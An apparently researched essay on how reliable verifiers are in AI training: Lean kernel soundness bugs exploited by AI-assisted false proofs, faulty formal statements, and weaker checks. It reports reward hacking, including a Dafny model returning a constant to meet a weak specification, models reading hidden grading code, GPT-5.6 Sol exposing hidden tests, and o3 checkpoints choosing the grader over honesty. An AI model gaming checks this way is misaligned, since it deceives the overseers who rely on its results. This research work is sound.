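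### Bugs in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people also found soundness bugs in the kernel itself, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, explains that an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

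Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and according to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

The kernel had failed to check part of a complicated kind of type definition. Nanoda did not have that bug but had an unrelated one, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Kumar with showing that a single proof could exploit both bugs. It adds that the kernel bug could get past comparator. Agreement between two checkers is good evidence against an accidental error, but weaker evidence when somebody is searching for a proof that both wrongly accept.

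Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Openwall quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as warning that "this is going to keep happening". The August release fixed several more soundness bugs, including another that affected comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three soundness bugs that were found through adversarial testing with AI and fixed by September.

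More independent checkers would make such attacks harder. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists four kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how few they wrongly accept.

### Repairing the checker and the data

The best defence of premise 4 is that developers can repair a faulty pipeline and then recheck everything it accepted. Errors in human labels are harder to correct, because people have to judge each example again and may still disagree. Goedel-Prover's collection has accepted proofs for 928,000 statements. Rechecking one proof per statement, at about ten CPU-seconds each, would take the project's 8,000 CPUs about 20 minutes. Some valid proofs may fail the recheck only because it uses a newer version of Lean, but losing a few is often acceptable.

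Rechecking removes bad proofs from the training data, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them. If each round of training starts from the same base model, the developer can retrain that model on the remaining proofs. In continuous reinforcement learning, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint, and the LongCat run suggests choosing one from well before the first visible sign of trouble.

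Someone also has to notice the fault. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on how hard that will be. Max bets that within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max's reason is that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and it is unclear whether some of the soundness bugs OpenAI reported were found through such cheating.

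Thomas also expects cheating and more kernel bugs, but thinks experts would expose a false proof sooner because Lean gives them many ways to inspect it. For example, writing out the flawed definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Developers could automate that test, but Thomas's broader argument depends on experts designing new tests for a suspicious proof. Experts would examine few of the proofs in a training loop this closely, so a new kind of trick could spread for many rounds before anyone looked for it.

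## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Premise 5, that whatever the pipeline proves is what somebody wanted proved, fails when a formal statement differs from what its author meant. The effect of such a statement on training depends largely on whether the prover can prove it.

### How a statement can be faulty

A statement may be weaker than its author intended. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about a triangle and determine when the two sides are equal. Several widely used versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also give a more drastic example, a textbook exercise about finding a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially.

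Other statements describe a different problem from the original. Erdős problem 507 is about the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points in a set. According to *h1* (2026), the paper on the prover of that name, a Lean version used signed areas, which can be negative, and allowed one point to serve as two corners. A proof of that version would not establish the intended result.

A translation can also turn a true claim into a false one, which no prover can prove. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This example is adapted from one by Ammanamanchi and colleagues:

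```lean
theorem find_day (t : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := by sorry
```

With ordinary subtraction, the expression equals 160 only when t is 2. But t² is smaller than 12t for every t from 1 to 6, so Lean evaluates t² − 12t as 0 and the whole expression as 180. Declaring t an integer would fix the theorem.

Finally, a statement is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other:

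```lean
theorem anything (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : 2 = 5 := by omega
```

No number is both below and above zero, and anything follows from a contradiction. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

An early version of the benchmark CombiBench contained a subtler case, a problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and the assumptions were contradictory. A model proved the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics.

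### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for such faults and ran them on 13 released variants of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs reported 4,833 findings in about 10,300 statements. According to the paper's abstract, 398 of the findings came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions are contradictory.

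Dividing the number of findings by the number of statements would not give an error rate, because the 13 variants overlap heavily and one statement can produce several findings. For example, two versions of miniF2F that contain the same statements contributed 74 findings each.

Most of the programs' findings are only warnings. When a statement contains a division, for example, a program tries to prove that the divisor is not zero and issues a warning if it cannot. The team checked 55 warnings in ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. The programs also miss many real faults, because they cannot detect when a statement leaves out part of the original problem.

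The 398 certified findings are a mixture too. Half are axioms in ProverBench's files. A prover could exploit them, but they are not mistranslations.

To see how faults affect scores, the team corrected 20 statements certified as faulty. The originals were unprovable, so neither prover had solved any. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Repairing weak statements lowered scores instead, and the provers did worse on ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in an overall score, so a plausible score is not evidence that a benchmark's statements are sound.

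*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 of the 488 problems in the miniF2F benchmark, about 3%, were unprovable because of errors such as missing brackets and wrong library functions. It also found statements that were much easier than the original problems.

### Mistakes by experts

Expert translators make these mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading mathematics journal. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The team fixed these mistakes before releasing the dataset.

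For seven other papers, the audit found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem's bound contains the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, but the paper does not say that ℓ must be at least 2. A literal translation of such a theorem would be unprovable, so a translator has to work out what its authors meant.

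*Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean, lists 18 faulty statements in its own source material. Some are false as written, and one refers to an interval "as above" without defining it. These statements explain little of the gap between the share of translations that compile and the share that are faithful. For a model listed as Goedel Prover, leaving them out reduced the gap only from 14.5 percentage points to 14.4.

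*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large public collection of research problems formalized in Lean, started by Google DeepMind, and distinguishes among translation errors, unstated conventions and mistakes in the source. According to Browning and colleagues, contributors had made 511 fixes to the collection of 3,604 formalized statements by early October 2026. These figures don't give an error rate, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others may contain undiscovered faults.

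### Testing what Lean can catch

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) directly tested which kinds of error Lean can catch. Their system plays unfamiliar video games, works out the rules, writes them in Lean and proves whether a level can be won. In tests published in October 2026, they inserted errors into three models of games.

| Inserted error | Errors caught |
|---|---|
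| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Lean model that disagrees with its Python version | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 6 of 6, by a separate audit |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 |

The kernel accepts vacuous theorems, so the team needed a separate audit of the statements to flag them. Nothing in the procedure caught the wrong rules or goals, because the proofs were correct for the rules and goals as written.

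Similar errors arose without any tampering. The team gave the system two levels, each with a budget one unit too small to win. All six runs produced valid Lean proofs that the level was impossible under the rules the system had learned. But two runs overestimated the budget needed to win, one by one unit and the other by ten, because the learned rules were stricter than the game's. In one of these two runs, the system had missed that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it.

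The team then told the system that a lower-cost win existed, but not what it cost or which rule was wrong. The system went back to the game, corrected its rules and proved the right bounds. Lean had no access to the game, so the information needed for the correction had to come from outside Lean.

A valid proof from wrong rules can still help locate the mistake. In one level of a game, Claude Opus 5.5 had to find a move where a faulty model of the game disagreed with the real game. It succeeded in 29 of 42 runs when it had a list of the rules the proof relied on, and in 16 of 42 without the list.

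### Why easy mistakes accumulate

A prover cannot prove a false statement unless the pipeline has a loophole, so false translations drop out of the training data. Accidentally trivial statements become overrepresented, because the prover solves them more often than the rest.

Suppose a model translates 1,000 problems and 5% of the statements come out trivial by accident. The prover solves 90% of those 50 statements and 20% of the other 950, which gives 45 trivial proofs and 190 others. Trivial statements make up 45/235, or about 19%, of the accepted data. Filtering by proof almost quadruples their share, even though every verdict is correct.

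In general, the ratio of trivial statements to others grows by a factor equal to the ratio of the two success rates, here 90/20 = 4.5. The effect is therefore strongest when the other statements are hard:

| Share of the other statements solved | Trivial share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

Developers add harder problems as a prover improves, which moves the loop down this table. Harder material may also be harder to translate. *ReForm* (2025) reports that people who checked its system's translations confirmed 86.1% on miniF2F but only 69.4% on the more abstract ProofNet.

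Some common practices limit the accumulation. One is to keep only one proof per statement. If the prover has an independent 20% chance of proving a nontrivial statement on each attempt, it will prove about 97% of them within 16 attempts, and the trivial share will stay near 5%. Another is to train only on problems that the prover solves at most half the time, which would exclude most trivial statements. But this filter would keep a vacuous statement whose contradiction is hard to spot, because the prover would succeed only occasionally, making the statement look like a useful hard problem.

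No known training run has measured this enrichment. A developer could measure it by having experts judge a random sample of all translated statements and another of those with accepted proofs. The high share of mistranslations among Goedel-Prover's unproved statements fits the expectation that false statements are filtered out, but it doesn't show how many of the proved statements were trivial.

The closest evidence comes from *Formal Conjectures*. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in that collection, and inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". We would expect this from the table when most of the correctly stated problems are beyond the prover. But the collection is a benchmark, and the paper doesn't report what share of the proofs involved faulty statements.

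Accounts can differ even on what was wrong with a single Lean statement. The prover Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the proof exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports only that the Lean statement had an unintended extra assumption, which the proof did not use. Both accounts could be right if the statement had two separate faults.

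How much unfaithful statements harm training is also uncertain. A correct proof of an unintended theorem can still teach useful techniques, and Wu and colleagues' prover improved even though most of its sampled translations were imperfect. Vacuous statements seem more likely to do harm, because they reward a prover for searching for contradictions in the assumptions. A prover that does this wastes attempts on most sound problems and scores points on benchmarks that also contain vacuous statements.

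### Programs that meet weak specifications

In verified software, the formal statement is a specification of what a program must do. If the specification does not constrain the result, any program that runs safely and finishes can satisfy it. A specification that constrains the result only weakly is more misleading than one that does not constrain it at all, because it looks like a real requirement.

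In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. The tasks were ordinary programming problems with formal specifications. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. During training, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

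Some of the verified programs did not solve their problems. One task concerned packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. In simplified form, the model's answer was:

```dafny
method Pack(sizes: seq<int>, boxes: int) returns (answer: int)
  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and the program satisfies it for every input. The training code already gave no reward for changing the specification or switching off verification, but the model had done neither.

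In another task, the specification included a function that computed the required area of a farm, and the model earned full reward by calling that function, without having to work anything out. The program is correct, so this problem is different from the one in the cowbell task.

Tan examined outputs for only five test problems, so the thesis does not establish how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then had another language model rate the tasks and removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filtered tasks were also harder and came from more sources, so the lower reward does not measure earlier cheating. A later version let the model revise its programs using the verifier's error messages, and the model's pass rate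 on filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Checking statements with models

The cheapest remedy for large datasets is to have a language model judge whether each formal statement matches its source. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of one such judge. The system looks for mistakes in ordinary written proofs by translating individual steps into Lean, and uses a Lean proof as evidence only if the judge accepts the translation.

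Two experts reviewed 135 translations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful translations, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. About 89% of the accepted translations were faithful, compared with 85% before filtering. Six of the 13 unfaithful translations it accepted were vacuous or trivial, the kind a prover is most likely to solve.

With the same error rates, this judge would reduce the trivial share in the earlier example only from 19% to about 14%. The estimate is rough because a sample of 20 unfaithful translations is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 43% to 82%.

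Asking a judge several times helps only if the rule for combining its answers is strict enough. *Goedel-Prover* kept a translation if at least two of four judgements were favourable. If each judgement independently accepted 65% of unfaithful translations, that rule would accept 87% of them. Requiring all four judgements to be favourable would accept 18%, but would also discard about 30% of the faithful translations. Repeated judgements by one model are unlikely to be independent, so a stricter rule would probably help less than this.

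A filter that misses some unfaithful statements can still be valuable. Wang and colleagues' full system, running on GPT-5.4, correctly located the first mistake in 81% of olympiad proofs, or recognized that there was none. Loosening the filter let through more proofs of unfaithful statements, which reduced this to 71% and erased the system's advantage over GPT-5.4 reading the proofs without Lean (72%).

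Requiring two different models to agree may be safer. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted, and scored three below the threshold for faithfulness. The review covered only accepted translations, so it doesn't show how many faithful ones the models rejected.

A model judge can estimate a system's overall accuracy well even when it is often wrong about individual statements. *ReForm* puts model judges' error rate at about 14%. Yet its judge rated 87.7% of the system's miniF2F translations as correct, close to the 86.1% that people confirmed, perhaps because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Such an estimate may be good enough for comparing translation systems, but a training filter depends on each verdict.

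Models can also search for specific kinds of fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct. A developer with plenty of data might accept that many false alarms, but discarding every flagged problem could remove whole kinds of mathematics that the model tends to misjudge. If a loop also trained its translator on the judge's verdicts, the translator could converge on the judge's mistakes, as in any loop with a biased verifier.

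Another approach is back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean statement back into English and a person or a second model compares the result with the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* compared model-judged back-translation with human checking and found errors in both directions. One weakness is that the back-translation may include "t² − 12t" without mentioning that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero.

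### Mechanical tests and human review

Some faulty statements can be proved false. A program can try small numbers to find a counterexample, or a prover can try to prove the statement's negation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that did this with a mistranslated problem about four prime numbers. A disproof shows that the formal statement is false, but the error may be in the original problem rather than the translation. Failing to find a disproof is weak evidence that the statement is true, because the disproof may be too hard to find.

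These methods cannot detect a vacuous statement, because it is technically true and has no counterexample. To catch one, the prover has to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. They also fail on a statement that is true but too weak.

Testing what a statement allows can show that it is too weak. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* write small theorems that should hold if a definition is right, and these tests, together with other basic facts about definitions, make up 36% of the collection. Developers of verified software could also check whether a specification accepts obviously wrong programs, such as one that always returns zero.

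Researchers still measure the other methods against human review, but it is fallible too. Browning and colleagues' reviewers missed mistakes in 11 of 50 statements. AI audits exposed these mistakes, but people still had to check the audits' suggestions. Combining the two seems to have worked well, since by early October 2026 provers had proved 40 of the 50 published statements and nobody had found another mistranslation. But seven people had spent ten months on those 50 statements, whereas the pool for *Goedel-Prover* contained 1.64 million.

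## Where no proof checker can judge

Most of the tasks people give language models have no formal statement. Nobody can express an essay's persuasiveness as a Lean theorem, and mathematicians have not formalized most current research. Developers who train models on such work rely on weaker verifiers: software tests, checks of single steps, judgements by other models and the model's own confidence, listed roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

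### Software tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose the tests for a leap-year function are that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 2023 is not. Both of these programs pass:

```python
def leap_a(year): return year % 4 == 0
def leap_b(year): return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function `leap_a` wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The function `leap_b` just copies the answers and is wrong about 2028. A proof checker with the right specification would reject both, but a training loop that relied on these tests would keep them. More tests help, but slowly. A program wrong on 10% of inputs still passes ten random tests 35% of the time.

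*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, counts only programs like `leap_b` as cheating. Its monitor looks for fixed answers and values copied from the visible tests, rather than for hidden-test failures, which an ordinary bug can also cause. The distinction matters in a training loop because copied answers, like fake proofs, teach the same shortcut each time.

One way to detect reward hacking is to use a stricter check that doesn't affect the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming tasks and rewards whatever passes a leaky evaluator. A strict evaluator only audits the results, so the models aren't trained to satisfy it.

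Hidden tests are a common defence, but capable models look for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On tasks designed to reveal such behaviour, the checkpoints searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples. The paper also reports that when METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with that agent set-up. A prover would gain much less by reading Lean's code, because the kernel may have bugs but contains no hidden answers.

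### Checks of single steps

Ordinary written reasoning can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested a filter meant to catch such cases. Zhang called the method Symbolic Recursive Self-Alignment in an earlier version from March 2026.

Zhang's filter first compares the final answer with the known one. It then uses SymPy, a computer algebra library, to recalculate equations in the solution, such as "9 × 5 = 50". It also checks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

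The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. It trained on the solutions that passed and repeated the process for five rounds, each time starting from the previous round's weights. Before training, it scored 80.5% on GSM8K's test problems and 45.5% on MATH-500, a harder set that it never trained on. The last column measures how much wording different solutions to the same problem share, so lower values mean more varied wording.

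| Solutions kept for training | Share kept in round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 | Overlap, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 12.5% | 81.2% | 73.2% | 41.4% | 0.64 |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 80% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 48.0% | 0.40 |
| Those with the correct answer | 78% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 46.2% | 0.41 |
| Those that also pass the step checks | 52% | 86.7% | 91.0% | 51.2% | 0.35 |

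Accuracy levelled off after two rounds with answer checking alone but kept rising with step checks. The step-checked model trained on a third fewer solutions in the first round, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Repeated evaluations of one model varied by one or two points, much less than the five-point lead on GSM8K. The comparison with unchecked training is harder to interpret, because the unchecked model trained on only about a sixth as many solutions as the answer-checked one.

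On GSM8K, keeping the model's most common answer worked almost as well as keeping the correct one, even though it used no outside information. This is less surprising given that the model started out right 80% of the time. When its most common answer is wrong, the same rule would reinforce the mistake.

The step check is far weaker than Lean. It accepts a solution if at least 80% of the expressions it finds are correct, so a solution with one wrong expression in five can pass. A solution without any recognizable arithmetic passes this check automatically. By the final round, about 12% of the correct solutions passed this way. Recalculating "9 × 5" also doesn't show that the problem called for multiplication. Checking the final answer against a known one catches many such errors, but it limits the method to problems that have already been solved.

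### Judgement by other models

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records what happened when a system of language models worked on an open research problem and other language models judged the results. The problem concerns two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know that a suitable code can survive the loss of 3/5 of the bits and that no code can survive the loss of 2/3, but they don't know where the limit lies between these values.

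The system ran three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time, at a total cost of $5,694. The runs produced twelve purportedly complete solutions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed each one, and the system would accept a solution only if all three approved.

The system accepted none of the twelve cases, but ten of them could not have been accepted whatever the other reviewers concluded. In those ten, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an answer the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection without alerting the operators.

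In three cases, Gemini approved a solution that GPT rejected. In one review, Gemini described the argument as "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert has ruled on the three disagreements, but Xu and colleagues still regard the problem as open. If Gemini had been the only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times.

Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run in which Gemini also wrote the proofs, so Gemini must have written at least one of the three it approved. The traces cannot show whether GPT's reviews helped because GPT is a different model or because it was not grading its own work.

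None of the models were retrained during these runs, but the system kept a library of lemmas that later attempts could consult, so it passed on old output much as a training set does. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One was a reviewer's remark that a calculation gives 4/9, not 5/8, stored without the argument it corrected. About 12% of the library's answers to the provers cited at least one lemma taken from these reviews. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm.

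Training against a judge adds another problem when the model and the judge are the same network. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a model that grades its own responses against a checklist and describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything. Because the weights are shared, the average reward can rise either when the model writes more of what the judge already scores highly or when the judge becomes more lenient, and ordinary training does not favor better work over leniency. Unless the training objective counteracts this drift, performance on the task can fall. A frozen judge, like the one in Bailey and colleagues' self-play loop, cannot become more lenient, though a model can still learn to exploit the judge's existing mistakes.

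*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes training against a verifier as replacing a model's imitation of itself with imitation of the verifier, and limits how far the true average reward can fall below the reported one. If rewards lie between 0 and C, the true average is eventually at least the verifier's reported average minus C√(2ε), where ε is the KL divergence between the verifier and the truth. With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2, so a reported average of 0.9 guarantees a true average of at least 0.7. Halving the penalty requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value.

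A developer could estimate ε by testing the verifier on difficult examples held out of training. But training changes what the model writes and can steer it toward errors the verifier misses, so an estimate made before training may be too low afterwards.

### A model's own confidence

The weakest check uses no outside judge: the model filters its own outputs according to its internal confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially under recursive training without enough real data, and that this filtering can prevent that growth even when all the training data is synthetic.

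The word "self" is slightly misleading here because the later models do not grade themselves. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) points out that the confidence scores in the theorem's setting come from the fixed base model, which rates several candidate answers to each prompt. The grading standard therefore cannot become more lenient as training proceeds.

This fits a pattern in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), which sorts earlier results into three groups. Loops that mainly recycle a model's own output tend to fail, while loops with hard verifiers such as Lean and loops with softer but stable references succeed. A frozen base model is a softer reference. It can reject later mistakes that it rates as unlikely, but it would keep accepting any error that it rated as likely from the start.

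For such a filter to remove errors, the model must also be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This did not hold in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, where the transformer's own ratings often failed to identify its correct answers.

Sumit and colleagues tested what happens when the current model scores the answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, train on its answers and repeat this for five rounds. Without a filter, accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, and these are the kind of answers a confidence filter would favor.

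A model that started out calibrated became about 4.6 points overconfident when trained on only the more confident half of each round's answers. A model trained on a random half stayed within half a point of calibrated, on average. Accuracy was almost the same for both. The filtered version ran only once, and because the model gave one answer per question, the filter chose among questions instead of among candidate answers. The result is a reason for caution about using confidence as a shortcut for filtering, but it does not contradict the theorem.

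The unfiltered loop also lost variety, for reasons that had little to do with wrong answers. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are, fell by 60% over four rounds. In theory, training a model on samples from its own distribution shouldn't change that distribution on average, because training reinforces each output in proportion to how often it already occurs. The standard loop departed from this ideal because it cut off unlikely tokens during sampling and trained on each answer twice. In a single run without either practice, entropy stayed flat. The same two practices could narrow the output of a loop with a proof checker, even if every proof remained valid.

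### What happens to abilities that nobody checks

A prover can improve at Lean while getting worse at other tasks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares Meituan's prover with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a general reasoning model that the company developed from the same base. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but neither model was trained from the other.

| Benchmark | General model | Prover trained on Lean |
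|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English (mathematics) | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese (mathematics) | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The prover scores 0.9 points lower on average across the eight benchmarks. The LongCat team attributes the loss to training on formal reasoning and considers it acceptable. The team had mixed a large amount of general data into the training to preserve the abilities these benchmarks test, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of Lean training alone. All eight benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, so they don't measure advice, essays or judgement, where a loss would be harder to notice.

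Evidence of positive transfer is more limited. In Zhang's experiment, step-checked training on school problems raised the score on the harder MATH-500 by 5.7 points, with most of the gain in algebra and number theory. Geometry and combinatorics improved less because arithmetic checks are less useful there.

General training has helped with some parts of formal work. According to the LongCat report, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had no special training in autoformalization, yet they produced an acceptable Lean translation for 93.5% and 90.8% of PutnamBench problems within eight attempts. The best specialized open model from other developers managed 85.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was weaker at proving, where it solved 56.2% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2. Those general models date from 2025, and developers now build many of the strongest proving systems around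 their successors.

### Learning to please the grader

Training with automatic rewards can also change what a model is trying to do. If a grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is to do the task acts the same way as one whose goal is to get the grader's reward. A perfect checker therefore cannot distinguish them, and their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

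Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts artificially. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

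In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often two checkpoints from the o3 run broke it.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more often as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little.

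Højmark and colleagues found this tendency was stronger in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A faulty checking pipeline could therefore do damage beyond accepting false proofs, if the model also learns to treat approval as the goal.

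These checkpoints had received no safety training, and their beliefs about graders were artificial, so the percentages don't predict how a released product would behave. The experiment also didn't involve a prover trained only with Lean, and such training might give little incentive to form beliefs about graders. The risk seems greater for a general model trained under many different graders, because learning to work out what a grader rewards is useful under all of them.

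### Whether general skill will follow

One view is that models will learn skills from tasks with reliable checks that carry over to tasks without them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* comes close to this when it says that developers lack trustworthy reward, not text. The ability to plan a long proof, find a mistake in it and abandon a failed approach could be useful outside mathematics. The gains on MATH-500 modestly support this view, but they come from a neighbouring subject that also has checkable answers.

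The opposing view is that abilities without a clear training signal will fall behind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola offer a possible explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026). They argue that some mental functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, adapting to change, and social and common-sense reasoning. Models would then learn these functions poorly from behavioural data, and current benchmarks hardly measure them.

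If skills transfer only partially, both sides would be partly right. In Zhang's run, the score rose by 10.5 points on the kind of problem the model trained on and by 5.7 on the harder kind, so both improved but the gap between them grew. If transfer to open-ended work is weaker still, training on checkable tasks would improve open-ended work but leave it further behind checkable work. The evidence so far fits partial transfer better than full transfer.

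The gap is hard to measure because benchmarks for open-ended work need a person or a model to judge the answers. A model that has learned to please graders may score higher on these benchmarks than its work deserves, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.
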